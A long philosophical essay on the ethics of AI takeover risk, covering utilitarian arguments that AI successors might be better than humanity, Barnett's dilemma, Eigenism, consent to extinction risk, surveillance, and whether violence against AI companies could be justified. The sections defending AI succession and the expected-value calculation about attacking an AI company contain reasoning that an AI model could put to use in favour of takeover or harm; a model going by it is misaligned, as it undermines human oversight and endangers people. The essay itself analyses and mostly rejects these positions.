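Hendrycks is more worried about cases where nobody can guarantee both human survival and a vast, happy AI population. Suppose the public votes to keep humans in control of AI permanently. A utilitarian might think this would make the future only a hundredth as good as one run by flourishing AIs. On that estimate, releasing AIs that could seize control would have higher expected value if it had more than a 1% chance of leading to the better future, even if every human died.

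As evidence that people in the industry think this way, Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and about 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. The essay gives no survey or method behind these estimates. Hendrycks also lists people in influential posts at AI companies who have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Much of this list consists of friendships and marriages, which are little evidence of what anyone would do with a superintelligence. Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of these people would endorse extinction.

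The philosopher Matthew Adelstein has proposed handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer important moral questions correctly. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, though he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

Hendrycks distinguishes utilitarians from accelerationists, who want more intelligence, complexity and energy use. Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, calls succession to AI inevitable and says we should not resist it. Even if succession were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Sutton compares making AI to having children and says there is nothing "sacred" about humankind. Guillaume Verdon, another accelerationist, thinks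 that attachment to the human form would hold back the growth of intelligence. A galaxy of brilliant machines with no experiences could satisfy an accelerationist, but a utilitarian would consider it worthless.

Some people openly hope AI will replace humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor". When former congressman Brad Carson said he wanted AI to remain a tool, the organiser told him that most of the room disagreed.

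Hendrycks's critics in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* reply that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction. They add that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs might have no wellbeing, might suffer, or might fail to build a good future. One critic also objects that Hendrycks rejects impartiality merely because he dislikes its conclusion, and notes that slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too. The comparison is limited because slave owners stood to lose an unjust advantage, not everyone's life. If a principle implies that everyone should die, that is some evidence against it.

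Impartiality also creates difficulties for people outside AI companies. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong examine three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AIs. They find that all three adopt principles that could give human interests very low priority, and then play down this implication.

### Barnett's dilemma

Matthew Barnett, who elsewhere defends putting living people first, argues in *The standard case for delaying AI* that people who want to slow AI down cannot easily appeal to the size of the future. AIs that killed everyone might carry on civilisation themselves, whereas an asteroid that did so would end it. Anyone who wants a pause for the sake of possible future humans must therefore explain why possible future AIs don't also count.

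Anyone who appeals instead to the interests of living people must count the deaths during a pause. Barnett imagines a ten-year pause that halves a 2% risk of extinction. It would save about 80 million living people in expectation, but about 680 million people would die during those ten years. He makes the generous assumption that AI could have saved all of them.

Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species as a category. He claims that an AI takeover need not destroy most of the future's value, though he does not think extinction would be acceptable and says it would be terrible for the people alive at the time.

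The second half of the dilemma is strong if the risk is low and a pause lowers it slowly. The first half is weaker than it looks, because replacement by AIs could still lose an enormous amount of value. Let R be the expected value of an AI-run future divided by the expected value of a human-run one. Bostrom's exchange rate between delay and extinction risk then becomes roughly

d = Δp × (1 − R) × T

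If R is zero, as "Astronomical Waste" in effect assumes, and there are a billion usable years (T), reducing the risk by one percentage point (Δp) justifies a delay of up to ten million years. If R is 0.9, meaning that an AI-run future would be 90% as good as a human-run one, the same reduction justifies a delay of up to a million years. The maximum falls below one year only if R is above 0.9999999. An impartial longtermist should therefore accept a long pause even if they expect an AI-run future to be almost as good as a human-run one.

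If R is above 1, the argument reverses and becomes a reason to welcome a takeover. Barnett told one critic that AI civilisation might be much better or much worse than ours and that we should suspend judgement. If he is right, we can't use the far future to assess takeover risk, and we may have to decide based on the interests of living people.

### Whether AI successors would be worse

The most common reason for putting R below 1 is that AIs might not be conscious. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) argues that people often confuse consciousness with intelligence, and that the two are distinct. If so, a system could be clever enough to replace us without having any experiences. Barnett answers that many effective altruists are functionalists, who think consciousness depends on what a system computes and not on what it is made of, so they should expect some AIs to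 be conscious.

If AI successors had a 60% chance of being conscious, and their lives would then be as good as ours, R would be 0.6. An additional 1% chance that they would be so happy that their future was worth a thousand times ours would raise R by 10. A utilitarian who multiplies small probabilities by vast stakes may then favour replacement, so uncertainty about AI minds doesn't automatically favour caution. In the interview that Qureshi and Wiblin published, Mogensen argues that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration, so even AIs without experiences might count morally.

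Other critics argue that AIs would have the wrong values. They say the next generation of humans will probably keep many of our values because humans share genes and culture, whereas an AI might keep very few. Barnett replies that developers will train AIs on human data, and that every generation already dies and leaves the world to people with somewhat different values. *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* calls the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view.

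One can reject that preference and still fear a takeover. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that most possible minds would not value diversity or sentience. If one of them gained control first, it would probably take the resources that other civilisations needed. Anyone who hopes for a future with strange and varied minds therefore has reason not to hand control to such a mind. The argument is good if training gives AIs more or less arbitrary goals, but weaker if training on human writing makes them care about what we care about. Nobody yet knows how far it does.

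The best utilitarian reason for caution is that people could create AI successors later but could not reverse extinction. A year's delay matters so little on the total view that it could easily be worth spending the year researching which systems are conscious and what makes their lives go well. So even someone who hopes AIs will replace us should usually want to wait. The main exception is a delay that would close off the opportunity, as a permanent ban would.

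Moral uncertainty also favours an arrangement that several views can accept. Suppose you are half convinced by total utilitarianism and half convinced that humanity's survival matters in itself. Keeping humans alive with 0.01% of the resources loses almost nothing on the total view and avoids a disaster on the other view. It would be reckless to give up that arrangement merely to start sooner.

Some of Barnett's critics accept that they value human civilisation for its own sake. He compares them to nationalists who care more about the nation than about its members. To test this attachment, he describes two futures. In one, everyone alive gets another century in utopia and dies painlessly, and then conscious aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone suffers for two years and dies in agony, and a new population of humans takes over. Barnett suspects that most people would choose the utopia.

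They probably would, but the futures differ in what happens to living people as well as in who comes next. The example suggests that people care more about their own lives than about the species, but they may still care about the species. Valuing humanity for its own sake therefore remains a good answer to Barnett. But this concern, like Scheffler's attachments, need not grow with the number of future people, so it may justify years of delay but not a million years of it.

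### Eigenism

Hendrycks wants to replace impartiality altogether. In place of utilitarianism, Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that each agent weigh everyone's wellbeing by how connected they are to that agent:

S = Σ c × w

Here w is an individual's wellbeing and c is their connectedness, the share of the agent's "pattern" of memories, values and relationships that the individual carries. When several individuals carry the same piece of the pattern, they split the credit for it. In Hendrycks's illustrative estimates, a typical person gives themselves a weight of 0.577, their spouse 0.093, an only child 0.085 and a foreign stranger about 6 × 10⁻¹³.

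A community can use the same formula, with the weights measuring how much of its shared history and culture each member carries. Trillions of barely happy AIs would carry only generic parts of that culture, such as language, and would have to share the weight given to those parts. Their combined weight is therefore limited, however many of them there are. They would also take weight away from happier humans, so adding them would lower the total.

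However, this protects humanity only against AIs that are less happy than we are. Suppose everyone in a community has a wellbeing of 1, for a total of 1, and AIs that carry 1% of its pattern replace them all. If each AI is a thousand times as happy as a human, the new total is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10. The formula limits how much numbers count but not how much intense happiness counts, so it can still favour replacement by the blissful AIs that worry Hendrycks.

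*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* also objects that, if everyone is miserable, the theory counts adding slightly less miserable people as an improvement, because they take over some of the weight. It adds that the estimated weights imply your enjoyment of one meal could matter more than feeding everyone in India. In the forum thread, a critic calculates that the family dog gets about three-quarters of the weight of all foreign strangers combined. Hendrycks warns that the estimates depend on guesses, but any weights that fall so steeply with distance will produce similar results.

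Eigenism offers an answer to Barnett, since unfamiliar AIs carry little of our pattern, but people living a million years from now would carry little of it too. Hendrycks accepts this, and says we have a strong duty to the world of our children and grandchildren but need not sacrifice the present for the distant future. An eigenist can therefore oppose a reckless launch, but not on the grounds that 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake.

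### Better futures

Utilitarians who want humanity to survive must still weigh survival against the quality of the future that follows. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. "Surviving" is the chance of avoiding a future with almost no value, and "Flourishing" is how good the future will be if we avoid that, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

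For illustration, MacAskill sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, so the expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 percentage points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk to survival.

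These figures compare solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. For smaller changes, a percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one of Surviving. If the same effort could raise Surviving by one point but Flourishing by less than an eighth of a point, it should go to survival. MacAskill thinks improving the future's quality is more neglected but probably harder, and concludes only that the two goals deserve roughly similar priority.

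The model can also justify enormous risks. With these numbers, an action that doubled the future's quality to 20% would be worth taking even if it cut the chance of survival from 80% to 41%. MacAskill does not recommend such gambles. He denies that people should always maximise the good by any means, and says that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival.

The model also depends on how good an AI-run future would be. MacAskill counts a misaligned takeover as a failure to survive, with a value near zero, the assumption Barnett disputes. If the AIs would build a future 5% as good as the best possible, preventing the takeover would gain only half as much as if their future were worth nothing. If their future would be 10% as good, preventing it would gain nothing on this measure. AI successors could match a human-run future more easily if we expect less of it.

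But expecting little of humanity is a poor reason to hurry. MacAskill thinks we have almost no idea what the best future would look like, so he does not want to commit the world to any particular utopia. He would aim first for "viatopia", his term for a condition in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful thought. Launching a superintelligence before anyone knows what it values, or whether it has experiences, would put that condition at risk. A delay would help bring about viatopia only if people used the time to improve their institutions and decide what rights AIs should have, as well as to make AI systems safer.

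## Consent, rights and the limits of emergency action

A surgeon may be certain that an operation would add ten years to your life and still have no right to perform it if you refuse. Likewise, a developer could correctly identify the best date to launch a superintelligence without having the right to launch it. Even if the calculations are correct, we need to know who may expose everyone to a risk of extinction, and what others may do to stop them.

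### Asking eight billion people

Häggström's taxi driver asks the passengers before trying to jump the bridge, but Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whom its models might endanger, as Häggström points out. The physicists who tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945 didn't ask anyone either, but they were working on a wartime secret, whereas OpenAI published its doubts. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, the company wrote that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and it released the model despite writing that the risks needed further research.

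Doctors need a patient's informed consent, but Häggström doubts that this rule works for projects that affect everybody. If each person had a veto, one refusal per million people would produce 8,000 vetoes worldwide, and nobody could ever have built a railway. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that people without a veto cannot opt out, so "informed consent" is the wrong name for what they give.

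Häggström asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead*, he says it is reasonable to require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks developers need such consent even if nobody dies, because successful AI would transform work and most of social life.

He also believes that a silent majority in the West wants to slow the race to superintelligence. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of American voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until someone proves it safe. Campaigners for stricter rules commissioned both polls, and many respondents had probably thought little about the subject, but the results are still some evidence that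 the public has not consented.

An election in one country would not be enough to establish consent. Americans are about 4% of the world's population and cannot consent for everyone else, even though the leading AI companies are American. Majorities also have limited authority over minorities. If three of four passengers vote to jump the bridge, the fourth still has a complaint. Democracies do impose some risks on people who voted against them, but the losing side can usually try to reverse the decision later. Extinction would make that impossible, which is a good reason to require more than a bare majority.

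*Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, argues that a small, unrepresentative group has built contested values into the study of extinction, including into what counts as a catastrophe, and calls for much wider public deliberation. Bostrom's definition, for instance, counts permanent stagnation as a catastrophe, however contented people are. An assembly of ordinary citizens could not settle by vote how likely an AI is to kill everyone, but it might well deny that permanent stagnation is a catastrophe, which would weaken one of the main objections to a permanent ban.

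### Whether waiting also imposes deaths

Nobody has asked dying patients whether developers should hold back a technology that might cure them. If launching requires consent, perhaps waiting does too.

Many philosophers think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. In Philippa Foot's example, rescuers are driving to save five people from drowning when they find someone trapped on the road ahead. They may not drive over that person, even though they would be allowed to leave one person to drown in order to save five others. On this view, a developer whose launch goes wrong and kills people does something worse than a developer that waits and fails to save people.

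This makes delay easier to justify, but the deaths during a delay still matter. If killing is ten times as bad as letting die, someone who counts only the living should accept a year's delay that lowers the risk by at least about 0.08 percentage points, rather than 0.8.

A government ban is harder to classify because, like Barnett's gun to the surgeon's head, it stops someone else from helping. But police who stopped Foot's rescuers from driving over the trapped person would not be killing the five swimmers. Similarly, a ban does not violate patients' rights if the launch would impose an unjustified risk on everyone else. Defenders of a ban still have to show that the risk is unjustified, and their argument would no longer apply if the system became safe.

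The person on the road in Foot's case gains nothing from the rescue, whereas most people might gain from the launch of an AI. A launch is therefore closer to surgery without consent. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, because they cannot ask and can reasonably presume that the patient would agree. Developers, however, can ask people, and some with terminal cancer would no doubt say yes. Doctors sometimes let such patients try experimental drugs, but a patient can take a drug without endangering anyone else, whereas a launch would also endanger people who had not agreed to it.

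### What a developer could justify to each person

Contractualists hold that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, a view whose best-known version is T. M. Scanlon's. They disagree about how to apply this to risk. One approach considers the complaints of whoever actually suffers harm. It seems too strict because it would forbid air travel, since a plane will sooner or later crash on someone whose death matters more than any passenger's holiday. The other approach compares people's prospects beforehand. It permits air travel because the risk to each person on the ground is tiny and most people benefit from a world with planes.

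Comparing people's prospects does not always favour caution about AI. In Bostrom's 2026 models, the sick do best with an early launch, while the young and healthy do best if developers wait until the risk is much lower. At a risk of 20%, each group could raise a serious objection. The young and healthy could object that a launch gambles with their lives for other people's benefit, and the sick that waiting takes away their only chance.

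Hansson's proposed test counts more clearly against the companies. It permits exposing someone to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from roads. AI companies endanger everyone, while their owners receive far more of the profits than most people do. Sharing the profits would make the arrangement fairer, but nobody could compensate the victims of extinction.

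Companies often reply that if they stop, someone less careful will continue. Anthropic gave this reason in February 2026 when it dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*. Launching first could improve everyone's chances if a rival would certainly launch something more dangerous. But this holds only if nobody can stop the rival, and every company can make the same argument. Häggström compares companies that reason this way to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting but all do worse than if they had cooperated.

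A company that relies on this argument should at least try to end the race. In July 2026, more than 1,000 technology workers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the US government to support a coordinated slowdown.

### The atrocity objection

Concern about extinction could also lead people to violate others' rights in order to prevent it. In *Against longtermism*, Torres calls longtermism possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today, though Torres once wrote a book defending its general idea.

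In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other cuts the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which also saves a million lives in expectation if 10¹⁴ future people are at stake. Torres thinks they would have to toss a coin. Torres also warns that people who believe so much is at stake may use extraordinary means against anyone in their way, and that longtermism contains the ingredients for genocide.

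Both buttons save people, so neither choice requires an atrocity. But suppose a ruler believes that killing a million people would cut the risk of extinction by two millionths of a percentage point. On the same estimate, this would save two million lives in expectation, so the massacre is the better choice if we only count expected lives.

Torres's quotations are weaker evidence than this example. Torres quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but omits the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should simply regard both the collapse and an existential catastrophe as unimaginably bad. Still, readers may draw conclusions that a writer did not intend. The essay in Prospect cites Hannah Arendt's work on totalitarianism as a warning against visions of the future so magnificent that living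 people seem expendable. The warning applies to people who would gamble everyone's lives on superintelligence and to those who would kill to prevent it.

### Surveillance

Bostrom (2019) discusses extreme preventive measures in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation by default. If someone discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from common materials, and one person in a million used it to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 attacks. Bostrom argues that only extremely effective policing could protect civilisation in such a world.

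Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1% of the world's output. He also considers locking up anyone with more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. He expects that after several cities had burned, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

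Bostrom does not recommend any of this outright. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress. He does not judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks overall. But he calls the danger of catastrophe a considerable reason to develop such powers, and suggests that governments might have to build the system in advance and keep it on standby. He admits that even an unused system might make oppression more likely. Critics are therefore right to worry about the argument, though some exaggerate what Bostrom concludes.

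The argument for emergency powers applies even if we count only people alive today, because someone with a 1% chance of destroying a city of a million people represents 10,000 expected deaths. Longtermists have an extra reason to resist such powers, because they could lead to a permanent global tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

A ban on superintelligence might need much less surveillance than the Panopticon. As long as the strongest models require enormous data centres, inspectors can watch buildings and chips instead of people. If better algorithms let small groups build dangerous systems on ordinary computers, enforcement would become much more intrusive. That possibility is another reason to prefer a temporary ban to a permanent one.

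### Whether constraints survive enormous stakes

Longtermists can answer Torres that the stakes principle applies only where there are no serious side-constraints, so Greaves and MacAskill's argument does not support a massacre. But this reply leaves open whether enough value could override the constraint against killing.

Many philosophers who believe in moral constraints on harming people are moderate deontologists. They hold that you may not kill one innocent person to save five, but that you may do so to save some much larger number. Suppose that number is a million. If 10¹⁴ future people are at stake, killing one person to cut the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save a million people in expectation. If 10²⁴ are at stake, a cut ten billion times smaller would be enough. With a large enough future population, even a tiny cut in risk would meet any fixed threshold.

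An absolute constraint avoids this result, but it forbids killing one person even to save everyone else. Counting only living people helps less than it might seem, because an act that lowered the risk of extinction by just over 0.01 percentage points would still save a million of them in expectation.

A more promising requirement is that the killing be very likely to save the lives that justify it. Killing one person to save a million for certain seems much easier to defend than killing one for a 1 in 100 million chance of saving 10¹⁴, although the expected number of lives saved is the same. Moderate deontologists would still have to say how likely success must be.

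Utilitarians do not believe in constraints of this kind, so they need a different reply. They usually say that people who feel compelled to kill for the greater good are probably mistaken, and that such killings set bad precedents and destroy trust. If those harms fall only on people alive today, the value of a vast future outweighs them. The reply works when the stakes are this large only if the killing might also make extinction more likely.

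Suppose an attack on an AI company has a 10% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Otherwise it raises the risk by 0.2 points, perhaps because companies stop listening to critics. On average, the attack raises the risk:

(0.9 × 0.2) − (0.1 × 1) = 0.08 percentage points

The attack is worse the more future people there are, unless its chance of success is above one in six, in which case the calculation favours it. Someone already drawn to violence is badly placed to judge whether the chance is 10% or 20%, and nobody else can check the estimate in time. Even a utilitarian therefore has good reason to follow a firm rule against violence instead of calculating afresh in each case.

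### Supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that leaders may override the rule against attacking civilians only in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and of an exceptional kind, such as the massacre or enslavement of a whole people. Walzer thinks Britain may have faced one while it stood almost alone against Nazi Germany and had few ways to fight back except by bombing cities. The emergency ended when the Soviet Union and the United States joined the war, but the bombing continued, and most of the German civilians it killed died after that point.

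Extinction is an exceptional danger, but AI probably does not yet pose an imminent one in Walzer's sense. Even a 10% risk within the decade leaves governments time to pass laws and negotiate, so killing civilians would not be a last resort. Walzer also reserves his exception for political leaders acting on behalf of a community, so private citizens cannot declare such an emergency themselves.

The imminence condition may be too strict if, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the last chance to act will come before any disaster is visible. We could instead require that the last chance be near, as in the example of the captive and the guard. But anyone can claim that the last chance is now, and the claim is very hard to check. It would be safer for legislatures to give governments limited emergency powers in advance, such as the power to shut down a data centre, with an expiry date and review by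 courts.

### Resignation, protest and violence

Employees can refuse to take part without violating anyone's rights. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which models learn from vast amounts of data. His departure removed someone whose work made models more capable. A safety researcher faces a harder choice about resigning, because a replacement might be less careful.

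Coxon called building superintelligence a "hubristic gamble" that companies should not decide on their own to take. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he urged other researchers to call for different conditions instead of telling themselves that "it's happening anyway". He said preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Some readers distrusted him. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* notes his background in London's "rationalist" subculture and calls popular versions of longtermism absurd. It adds that this does not show AI to be safe.

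Whistleblowers go further than employees who resign, because they reveal evidence that their employer wants to keep secret. This may break a confidentiality agreement, but a promise of silence is a minor constraint that should give way when many lives are at stake. Voters also cannot give informed consent to a danger that a company conceals. Taking the evidence to a regulator is usually better than publishing it, since technical details might help a reckless rival.

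Hunger strikers mainly put themselves at risk. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter stopped eating outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and other protesters did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Some protesters break the law. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes Wynd Kaufmyn, who locked OpenAI's doors during a demonstration, as the first person jailed over an anti-AI protest. Peaceful lawbreaking is easier to defend when protesters act openly and accept the punishment, because they are then appealing to the public instead of trying to overpower it.

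In April 2026, a 20-year-old man allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home. Nobody was injured. According to the FBI, the man carried a document about the danger of AI to humanity and about killing Altman (Duffy, 2026, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, CNN). The man's lawyer says he was having a mental health crisis and that prosecutors have overcharged him. The campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI disavowed violence. PauseAI said he had posted on its open forum but was not a formal member. Stop AI said he had asked whether talk of violence would get him banned from its forum, and that he stopped posting when told it would.

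If the allegations are true, the case supports Torres's fear that people who expect extinction may turn to violence. Duffy mentions no concern for the far future, so the case is not evidence against longtermism in particular. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, worries that such attacks will discredit a peaceful movement, but the sociologist Doug McAdam told Duffy that radical acts can also make a movement's moderates more credible. Campaigners should therefore argue not only that violence backfires but also that it violates the victim's rights.

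Campaigners could do wrong without attacking anyone. Herman Cappelen and two co-authors have suggested letting AI accidents happen so that the public will support a ban. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is permissible. They propose using anger about job losses instead, and suggest that campaigners might at first support faster automation, because workers "need to feel the pain". They call their own strategy ethically dubious, but less so than exploiting accidents, since firms already replace workers with machines for profit.

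Sterri and Skjelbred concede that the plan might fail if it became public, which is a strong objection to it. Campaigners who secretly encourage harm to change people's minds impose burdens without consent, which is what Häggström accuses AI companies of doing.

Supporters of a ban can instead make their case openly. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to suspend AI development until the United States has a federal regulator for it. Häggström wants strict American regulation, followed soon by binding international agreements. Campaigners for such agreements would have to persuade people who hope AI will save their lives, as well as people who fear it. If well-informed majorities around the world chose to accept the risk, campaigners who had demanded democratic consent could still argue that the choice was wrong, but they could no longer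 object that the public had not been consulted.
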